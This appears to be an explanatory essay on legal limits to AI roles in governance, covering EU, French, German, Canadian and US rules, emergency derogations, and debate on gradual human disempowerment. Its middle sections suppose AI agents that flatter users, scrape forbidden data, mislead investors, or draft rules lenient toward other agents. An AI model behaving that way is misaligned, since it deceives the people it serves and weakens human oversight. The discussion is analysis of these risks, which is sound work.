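# Legal limits on AI roles in governance and whether they survive emergencies

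## What counts as an AI role, a legal limit and an emergency

Legal limits on AI roles are rules about which tasks a government may give to an AI system, and on what terms. Some forbid a task outright, while others allow it only if a person makes the final choice or someone has tested the system first. A separate and much older body of law gives governments extra powers in wars, disasters and epidemics, and lets them temporarily suspend some ordinary rules. Whether a limit on AI survives an emergency depends on how these two bodies of law interact.

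### Advising, deciding and carrying out

An AI role is a task in public or economic life given to an AI system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, broadly defines an "AI system" as, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In government, such a system can advise, decide, or carry out what someone else has decided.

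French tax offices use AI as an adviser. The software searches aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools, and officials then investigate the properties it flags. Press reports have put its error rate as high as 30%, with solar panels mistaken for pools. These errors are much less serious than they would be if the software sent out tax bills itself, because it only points inspectors to properties.

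One example of a system that decides comes from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2023 the states relied on algorithms to work out who was still eligible. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, writes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* that programming errors, bad data and poor oversight led to hundreds of thousands of people wrongly losing their cover. These rule-based programs were far simpler than a modern language model, but they had the same role as a language model that decides who is eligible.

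Carrying out decisions is the least discussed of the roles. For example, an officer might approve a housing benefit claim, and an AI agent (a system that can act in other software by itself) might then send the payment, write to the claimant and update the file. The officer made the decision, but the agent can still do harm by paying the wrong account or by acting on a decision the officer has since withdrawn.

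The line between advising and deciding is troublesome because officials can cross it without anyone changing a rule. If a caseworker gets recommendations on two hundred files a day and accepts all but one or two, the recommendations are effectively the decisions, even if she formally has the authority to decide.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a private-sector version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt, and banks consult the score when someone applies for a loan. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. The Court had to determine whether the agency made such a decision by producing the score, or whether only the bank made a decision. An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that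 the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved in practice. They drew "strongly" on the score and nearly always refused a loan when it was poor. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when banks rely on it in this way.

This is a sensible answer, but it makes the legal category depend on how often the recipient rejects the system's output, which nobody can determine from the statute or the software. Canada's federal rules avoid this problem. They cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even where an officer makes the final one, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Nobody therefore has to prove how heavily the officer relied on the system.

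An AI system's advice can in effect become a decision when officials follow it out of habit, and also when the law attaches harsh consequences to it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used an algorithm to help estimate the risk of fraud, and under the rules of the time a family could be made to repay everything it had received on suspicion alone.

### Four kinds of limit

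**A ban on a use** forbids a task whatever safeguards the government offers. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal regulator, lists eight such bans in the EU AI Act. The ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV is a fixed limit because it makes no exception for circumstances. Several of the other bans do have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public places where this is strictly necessary in narrowly defined situations, and employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The ban on social scoring looks fixed, but applying it can require judging whether a person's treatment was out of proportion to their behaviour.

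**A duty to have a human decide** keeps the system in the advising role. It requires more than human oversight, which only requires that a person can understand, check, override or stop what the system does. A legislature can make this duty as fixed as any ban on paper, but the duty can weaken in practice without anyone suspending or amending it, because a hurried official who approves everything still formally makes the decisions.

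**A bar on office or legal personhood** concerns an AI's status. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and bear duties. Companies have it as well as people, so they can own buildings and be sued. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary by researchers who tracked American bills on the question, counts twelve states with bills since 2022 and four with laws (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee), though The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee as pending in June. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. Ohio's proposal, *H. B. No. 469*, would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or holding a decision-making role in a company. Its sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able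 to name "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". By March 2026 the bill had not moved past a House committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's status page.

Personhood bars are among the most fixed legal limits, and The Regulatory Review objects to them for that reason. They also prevent less than one might expect, since an AI system can still draft every decision a minister signs. They do ensure that a human is accountable for those decisions.

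**A procedural duty** allows the role but requires certain steps, such as testing the system, publishing an assessment or giving reasons to the person affected. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes live. The EU's equivalent for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses, is the conformity assessment, which checks beforehand that the system meets the Act's requirements. Procedural duties are the easiest limits to relax, since an authority can postpone a test without appearing to abolish the requirement. Hoffmann makes a more basic criticism of impact assessments in her Petrie-Flom Center piece, arguing that they presuppose the agency will deploy the system and so don't address whether AI should make the decision at all.

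A fixed limit has no exception written into it, but the legislature that passed it can usually change it. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers made these changes through the ordinary procedure, without a crisis, and delayed the requirements because technical standards were late.

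### What an emergency changes

A state of emergency is a legal condition, usually declared by the government, in which the executive gains powers it normally lacks. The International Law Association reviewed three decades of practice in the 2025 final report of its Committee on Human Rights in Times of Emergency. Of the 180 constitutions in the database it used, 166 had an emergency provision in 2021, and 123 allowed the government to suspend constitutional rights. The president or prime minister usually declares the emergency, and the legislature must often review the declaration within a set time. The executive can then generally issue decrees in place of legislation. Courts mostly become involved afterwards, and they are more willing to question a particular measure than to deny that there was an emergency.

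Canada, Japan and the United States are among the countries that do not let the government suspend constitutional rights. Their governments can still declare emergencies, and courts can count the crisis in a government's favour when deciding whether it had good reason to restrict a right.

The word "emergency" covers more than war and plague. In 2022 Moldova invoked the emergency clause of the European Convention on Human Rights over a shortage of natural gas. Some governments take extraordinary measures without declaring an emergency, which lawyers call a de facto emergency. If an exception to an AI rule requires a formal declaration, a government that has declared nothing cannot lawfully use it, whereas an exception for "urgent need" hardly requires the government to declare anything.

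Once there is an emergency, four legal devices can change what a rule demands, and people often mix them up.

A **derogation** is a permitted, temporary departure from a legal rule. The best-known model is Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) sets out its conditions. The emergency must threaten the life of the nation. The state must proclaim it officially, go no further than the situation strictly requires, and immediately notify the other parties to the treaty of what it has suspended and why. Some rights are non-derogable, meaning no state may suspend them even in such an emergency. These include the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and recognition as a person before the law, but not a right to have a human decide one's case.

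The UN Human Rights Committee also separates derogation from the restrictions that many rights allow in normal times. It thinks these restrictions, such as those on movement or assembly, are generally enough in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident.

A **waiver** is narrower. An official excuses one body from a rule in a particular case, and the rule stays in force for everyone else. The 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to Canada's directive has a section on seeking an exception, which is close to a waiver. A provision's label doesn't settle whether it is a waiver. Article 46 of the EU AI Act is titled "derogation", but it works much more like a waiver because it lets a national authority approve a specific high-risk system for a limited period while the conformity assessment is still going on.

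An **exemption** is part of the rule itself and excludes a whole class of cases, so nobody has to apply for it. The Canadian directive, for instance, exempts systems still in a test environment.

Unlike the other devices, a **sunset clause** ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Many constitutions, including those of France and Brazil, apply one to states of emergency, and a legislature can also apply one to a waiver.

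### A scarce drug in a pandemic

AI rationing has a modest precedent. In 2020, before a COVID-19 vaccine was available, American states had to ration monoclonal antibodies. Some, such as Utah and New York, used simple algorithms that gave priority partly by race or sex. Anyone could read the algorithms' logic, as the Petrie-Flom Center piece points out, so people could challenge it under anti-discrimination law.

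Now suppose a worse epidemic, an antiviral drug that will stretch to one patient in ten, and a health ministry that wants an AI system to allocate it. If the system ranks the patients and a doctor chooses among them, it is advising. If the ranking settles the matter, it is deciding. If it dispatches doses that a committee has already assigned, it is carrying out. (A doctor at three in the morning with the ranking in front of her may not feel much difference between the first two.)

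Suppose the law requires a published impact assessment and a human decision for every patient, but the assessment takes four months and there are too few doctors to review the cases. If the statute already contains an exemption for public health emergencies, the ministry can start the same day. Otherwise, it can ask the regulator for a waiver to run this one system while the assessment continues. A waiver will probably not be enough if the right to a human decision comes from a constitution or a treaty. The government then needs a derogation, if the text allows one. To derogate, it proclaims an emergency, suspends the right only as far as the situation requires, and reports what it has done. If the measure had a ninety-day sunset clause, the government would have to return to parliament to keep the system running after that.

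Some limits would still apply. Measures under a derogation from the UN Covenant may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or sex, so a patient could still challenge a ranking that did. Under a bar on AI personhood, the system could still run, but the minister could not treat it as the party at fault.

The hardest case is a statute that bars AI systems from deciding who receives life-saving treatment and provides no way to apply for permission. To use AI for these decisions, the government would have to amend the law, override it by emergency decree if the constitution permits that, or break it.

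People take one of four positions on such cases. Defenders of fixed limits hold that some AI roles should stay prohibited even in emergencies. Others would write the emergency exceptions in advance, with conditions and end dates, so that a government under pressure can act lawfully. A more permissive group would judge each AI role by its results, which for the drug means asking whether more patients survive than would have under the doctors' own choices. The fourth position is more a claim about how governments behave than a proposal. It holds that in a real crisis a government will do what it thinks it must, and no legal limit will stop it.

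## Why AI systems are expected to take on large economic and public roles

Many researchers expect governments to hand over far more to AI than jobs like finding swimming pools, and this is the main reason people care whether the legal limits on it would survive an emergency. These researchers note that current use is already broad, and argue that competition will push companies and states to replace people with AI even if nobody sets out to do so. Critics accept parts of this argument but disagree about who would lose power and how quickly.

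### What people have handed over so far

In April 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, released an unusually detailed inventory of 3,611 federal AI uses. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the others were still plans, which were included because OMB told agencies in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) to list every use from development or purchase to retirement.

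News reports put the growth in federal AI uses since 2024 at 105% or about 70%, depending on the baseline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) starts from 1,757 uses, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) starts from roughly 2,133. Both percentages probably exaggerate how much agencies' activities changed. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, but according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a spokeswoman said this mainly reflected new reporting of research projects. Excluding NASA, the government still added about 1,000 uses.

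The inventory leaves out AI uses by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and any national security uses elsewhere, which are the uses most likely to matter in a war. Outsiders learn about those from other sources, such as a Wall Street Journal report, mentioned in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), that the Defense Department had used Anthropic's model Claude in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. In October 2026 the senior minority-party members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the president's use of AI to inform military operations, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026).

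Much of what the inventory covers is office work, such as summarising documents and answering calls, but some uses are closer to exercising public power. Brookings counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits processing, and 170 at the Justice Department that support law enforcement. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds family welfare programmes, has tools that search for grants and job descriptions that breach the president's orders against diversity programmes.

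Agencies labelled 445 AI uses "high-impact", which means they must test the system, monitor it and meet other conditions. The label applies when AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Under the previous administration, the system only had to "significantly influence" the outcome. The new test requires separating advising from deciding, which is difficult, and an agency can avoid the label by saying that an official also considers other things. Between 2024 and 2025 agencies removed the stricter label from 32 uses, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices, and cited the "principal basis" test in more than half of these cases. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system meets the test. The federal personnel office has since advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants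 probably doesn't count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

The United Arab Emirates has made much larger promises. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet the following January, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). The system does now have an official position. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. That description doesn't explain what the system does at a meeting or whether anyone follows its advice, so the role could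 be anything from a serious source of analysis to a ceremonial title. (Albania has gone further and given an AI system the title of minister.)

A second Emirati plan probably matters more. In April 2026 the government said it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the state will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the change. The cabinet approved the first list of services in May, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The government may miss its target, but ministers assessed partly on speed have little reason to keep a person in a job that an agent could do.

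Private individuals are delegating too. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, mentions agents that buy household goods and book travel for their users. He also describes a startup founder who delegates market research, a product prototype and the investor pitch to a team of agents instead of hiring staff. Some websites let agents hire people for errands in the physical world. An agent that shops or books travel for someone has to send messages, accept terms and spend money in that person's name, so it both carries out decisions and makes many small ones.

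### Why competition might push people out

None of this amounts to people losing control of their governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that they could lose it, and argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without it. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends, and people's deliberate control also weakens because, for example, a strike achieves little against an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

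Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those other tasks as well. A company that insists on human review of every purchase or investment would then lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Employers and students may stop paying for training in a skill before AI has mastered it, because they expect it soon will. The resulting shortage of skilled people would give employers another reason to automate.

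In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

Labour's share of income held steady through a century of automation, which is some evidence against the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues. Their forecast depends on AI differing from every earlier machine by substituting for nearly all mental work, as they acknowledge.

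Beliefs and customs have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and persuade people, so an idea might thrive without benefiting its human followers.

The paper's example from culture is Sydney, a volatile, hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same persona in other companies' models. It did little damage. Of the three parts of the argument, the one about culture has the least evidence. It still matters to the law, because voters who get their news and advice from AI systems will also choose the legislators who regulate those systems.

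Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historians and political scientists who trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to that need. They compare a future in which governments rely less on their citizens with today's "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, don't have to tax their citizens much and tend to answer to them less. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI companies might also become less accountable to its citizens.

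Automating the police and the army would remove another check on rulers, who know that officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that replaces those officers with AI gains obedience, cuts administrative costs, and keeps up with rival states that are doing the same.

Norway has stayed democratic with very large oil revenues, so the comparison with oil is suggestive but not conclusive. Institutions that are already strong may survive after a government stops depending on its citizens, even though that dependence helped to create them.

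Some officials already talk as though they had no choice. In April 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called AI in the public sector "a matter of survival" (Global Government Forum). In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) quoted an IT official at the US Agriculture Department as saying that the department can no longer sustain human involvement. This pressure comes from staff cuts rather than from rival states, but the effect could be similar because nobody is left to check the system's advice.

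Kulveit and colleagues argue that state remedies such as taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer needed them for revenue. Legal limits on AI roles raise the same worry, since the state that writes and enforces them would have less and less need of the people they protect. On this account, legislatures should set such limits early, while citizens still have something the state needs.

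### Whether leaders and owners would lose power too

Tom Davidson, who researches AI risk, objects that the argument doesn't show how *everyone* could lose power. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, covers the same three areas. His objection depends on misalignment, which here means AI systems pursuing aims other than those of the people they work for.

Davidson argues that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Well-aligned AI systems could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among AI workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, because companies can copy the workers cheaply. Governments could tax whatever was left. In culture, the people with the money would still choose what to read and watch. Some would fall for manipulative products, but others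 would see those people doing badly and copy the people who were doing well.

Davidson objects most strongly to the argument about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, he argues, and honest, very capable AI advisers would warn them before their rivalry made them lose control. Such a small group could probably then reach an agreement. He guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a personal judgement that isn't based on a model. But he identifies a real gap in the case made by Kulveit and colleagues, who explain well why people would stop earning but much less well why AI systems would come to own things.

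Davidson also concedes that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they don't need, and that power could collect in the hands of owners, executives and officials without anyone plotting to take it. For public law, this concession matters more than the disagreement, because someone appealing against the loss of a disability benefit gains nothing from a few humans still being in charge at the top.

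Davidson's economic reply also depends heavily on law. Owners keep their income only while courts and police protect their property, and the law determines whether an AI system can own anything. Ohio's bill on AI personhood would bar AI systems from owning anything. If legislatures everywhere passed and enforced similar bans, his economic argument would be much stronger.

Davidson finds the best case he can build for the other side more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, selling systems that are slightly misaligned and subtly flattering. Customers buy these systems because they give an edge over other people, and gradually adopt beliefs that justify the purchase. Customers who want truthful systems become a shrinking minority.

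The two sides also disagree about timing. Davidson thinks society can wait, because a gradual problem will become clearer as it develops and people will have AI to help them solve it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that by then, people who want to reverse course will have lost the means to do so. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

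### AI agents in the legal system

Kulveit and colleagues devote only a few paragraphs to law. Kolt develops the topic much further and expects AI agents to be subjects, users, makers and enforcers of law.

They are **subjects** in a practical sense. One of the startup's agents might copy data from a website that forbids it, and another might exaggerate the company's prospects to investors. A person who did either could be liable, but the agent isn't a legal person, and a court may struggle to hold the founder responsible for something the founder neither ordered nor knew about.

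AI agents use the law when they buy data under a contract or negotiate a licence. If a seller didn't deliver, an agent might have reason to sue, but it currently has no standing to do so and could only ask a human to act for it.

AI systems have already done some of the work of making law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water-meter law written by ChatGPT. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI, and some American federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a system that is supposed to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*.

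Kolt's account of **enforcers** is mostly about the future. AI agents might look for benefit fraud or tax evasion, or watch street cameras and issue traffic fines. Later, officials might let them choose which laws to enforce and against whom.

Combining these roles creates a conflict of interest. An agent that helps write financial rules could make them lenient towards agents that trade. Kolt's real example is the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. In it, Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors and says they often supplied first drafts. This is weak evidence about legislation, because it is a company document and Anthropic invited the help, but it shows that people may share the writing of rules for AI with AI simply because the drafts are useful.

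If public institutions rely on a few models, a ministry might draft a statute with the same underlying model that a judge later uses to interpret it. A bias in that model could then affect both institutions, even though they are supposed to check each other.

Kolt also worries that AI agents could enforce laws perfectly. Police and inspectors miss most minor offences, which leaves room for civil disobedience and for testing a bad law in court. Agents that watched everything could eliminate that room. In an epidemic, officers who spot-check a curfew leave people some freedom, but software connected to every camera could fine everyone who stepped outside.

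Kolt says that his account mixes current practice with speculation and that nobody can predict exactly when or how the changes will come. Where AI helps write laws and judgments today, councils still vote on the laws and judges still sign the judgments. Current practice therefore supports the claim that AI systems are influential advisers better than the claim that they are independent lawmakers. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will ever fully replace officials. They argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without humans.

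### How fast institutions will let it happen

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The scenarios do assume this, but some prominent sceptics now share much of that assumption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They disagree with the forecasters about what happens next, because they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it happens.

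They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Their own tests also point to a limit in the technology, which does very well on tasks with easily checked answers but much less well on long, open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

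The American inventory fits their view fairly well. Of the uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were still in pilot or earlier. Brookings found several reasons for the delay. Agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, and AI changes a lot in that time. Fewer than 3% of the government's technical job advertisements since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Managers avoid risks, and some staff may hesitate to adopt tools that the administration has tied to job cuts.

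Brookings also lists low public trust as a factor slowing AI adoption. However, general distrust of AI is only a rough guide to what people would accept. The same person might refuse to let software decide her asylum claim but welcome it for renewing a passport, or might change her mind when the alternative is a six-month queue.

Some of these obstacles to rapid adoption are specific to one country. The Emirates' central government can order every ministry to adopt AI agents and give lower ratings to those that are slow. The pace there will still depend on institutions, but it could be very fast.

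Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and give bans on AI legal advice as an example of rules that hold back progress. They want institutions reformed so that society gets the benefits of AI, and much more spending on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when prevention fails.

If procurement rules, slow budgets and cautious managers are what keep AI out of important public roles, an emergency could bring it into those roles suddenly, even if the technology had not improved. A health ministry with emergency powers could buy a system without a tender, pay for it from a contingency fund and put it to work within days.

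## What existing law forbids AI systems to decide

Laws that deliberately keep AI out of public roles forbid less than people tend to assume, though procurement rules and slow budgets also keep it out of some roles, mostly unintentionally. Most rules on ordinary decisions, such as those about benefits, taxes and permits, only stop an authority from relying on a machine alone, and legislatures can usually make exceptions. The strictest prohibitions concern who may be a judge, a company director or a legal person.

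### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The standard example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

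European regulators read the word "solely" in Article 22 strictly. A decision still counts as solely automated if an official signs whatever the system produces. To fall outside the article, the decision must involve an official who has the authority and competence to change the result and who actually considers the case.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because banks nearly always followed it. The judges worried that counting only the bank's action as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the credit agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it usefully without knowing how the agency had worked it out. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, even though the text calls it a right, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*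 (2025), a case about a woman refused a cheap mobile phone contract, the Court added that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles used, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The person can insist on human intervention and contest the result under the first two exceptions, while the legislature chooses the safeguards under the third.

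Governments mostly need the third exception, and they can create it for themselves. The Dutch data protection act does this in very general terms. It lets organisations automate decisions where a legal duty or a public task requires it, provided the system doesn't profile people (evaluate their personal characteristics). A separate EU directive covering police forces similarly lets national law authorise automated decisions, as long as the person affected can get a human to intervene.

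Health data and other sensitive data have extra protection, and an automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A health ministry that wanted to use an AI ranking to decide who gets a scarce antiviral would therefore need such a law, because it could hardly treat a desperate patient's consent as freely given.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, calls the present rule a general ban and objects to the Commission's plan to move away from it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

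The Commission's wording would still permit automated decisions only in the same three situations. The bigger change is to the contract exception. At present, a company has trouble showing that automation is "necessary" if an employee could make the decision instead. Under the proposal, that would no longer matter. This would affect public authorities less than banks and employers, because authorities seldom rely on contracts with the people they decide about.

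National governments have resisted part of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but seems to keep the Commission's looser reading of "necessary".

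Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, explains that the institutions can't begin joint negotiations until Parliament has done so. The old Article 22 is therefore still the law.

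Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result before a human. The original, stricter rule now applies mainly to sensitive data.

### Self-learning systems in France, discretion in Germany

National law can be stricter than Article 22. In 2018 the French parliament allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged the law. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC because of its safeguards.

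An authority must tell the person that an algorithm produced the decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If a legally protected secret prevents that description, the authority can't rely solely on the algorithm. It also can't rely solely on the algorithm if the system processes sensitive data, so in France a doctor or an official would have to decide about the antiviral. People can also appeal, and whoever hears the appeal inside the administration can't rely solely on the algorithm either.

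The law also requires an authority to control its algorithm well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm treated a particular person. The Council concluded from this that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This plainly excludes a system that adjusts itself after every case. Its effect on language models is less clear, because their parameters normally stay the same until the developer releases a new version. An authority that tested and approved each version could argue that the model never revises its own rules. But the authority would still have to explain in detail why the model refused Mrs Martin's housing benefit, and nobody can yet do that reliably. The duty to explain is probably a bigger obstacle to using language models than the sentence about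 self-learning.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do, such as whether to order the owner of an illegally built garage to tear it down. A margin of assessment is the latitude courts allow officials in applying a vague standard, as when examiners grade a candidate.

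Unusually, the German test doesn't depend on how capable AI is. A system that made better discretionary choices than any official would still fall outside section 35a. The test also produces some awkward results, since the word "may" in a statute can be enough to exclude a simple permit that a computer could handle well.

Section 35a also covers less than it appears to. Taxes and social benefits, which account for a large share of the decisions Germans receive, have separate codes that allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A more specific federal statute can also override the section. It applies only to decisions that no person handles, so it doesn't cover a case where an official approves a draft, however much of the analysis the software did.

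### Bans and oversight in the EU AI Act

Only a few of the practices that Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids concern official decisions about people. One is using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts connected to a crime.

The ban on social scoring is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers scores that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and only where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A benefits office that used claim records to look for benefit fraud would have a decent argument that the context was related and the treatment justified and proportionate.

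One rule on live facial recognition is stricter and has no exceptions. Even where police may lawfully use the technology, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects solely because the system reported a match.

The two bans on sexual material that the European Union added in July took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The ban on child sexual abuse material still allows authorities to generate such material lawfully in criminal investigations, and allows testers to check whether a system complies.

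Article 14 instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the body using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift that requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

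Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a human to make the decision. A system that sorted welfare applications without anyone reading them could comply if a suitable person could follow what it was doing and step in. Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid this. Experiments on oversight test whether such a person would notice a mistake.

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet, because it is one of the high-risk requirements that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed, although there was no emergency. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration and public benefits, the regulation moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original date.

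The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and on national governments, which had been slow to set up their supervisory and assessment bodies. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission therefore cannot decide when the duties begin, though Parliament and the member states can still move the dates again.

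Public authorities may have much longer. The 2024 Act already set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for their use that were on the market or in service before the general requirements began, although Cooley lists the date as a new, extended deadline. The postponement delayed the start of the general requirements, so an agency that installs a system in November 2027 can run it until August 2030 before the requirements apply, unless someone significantly changes the design.

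### What American agencies must explain

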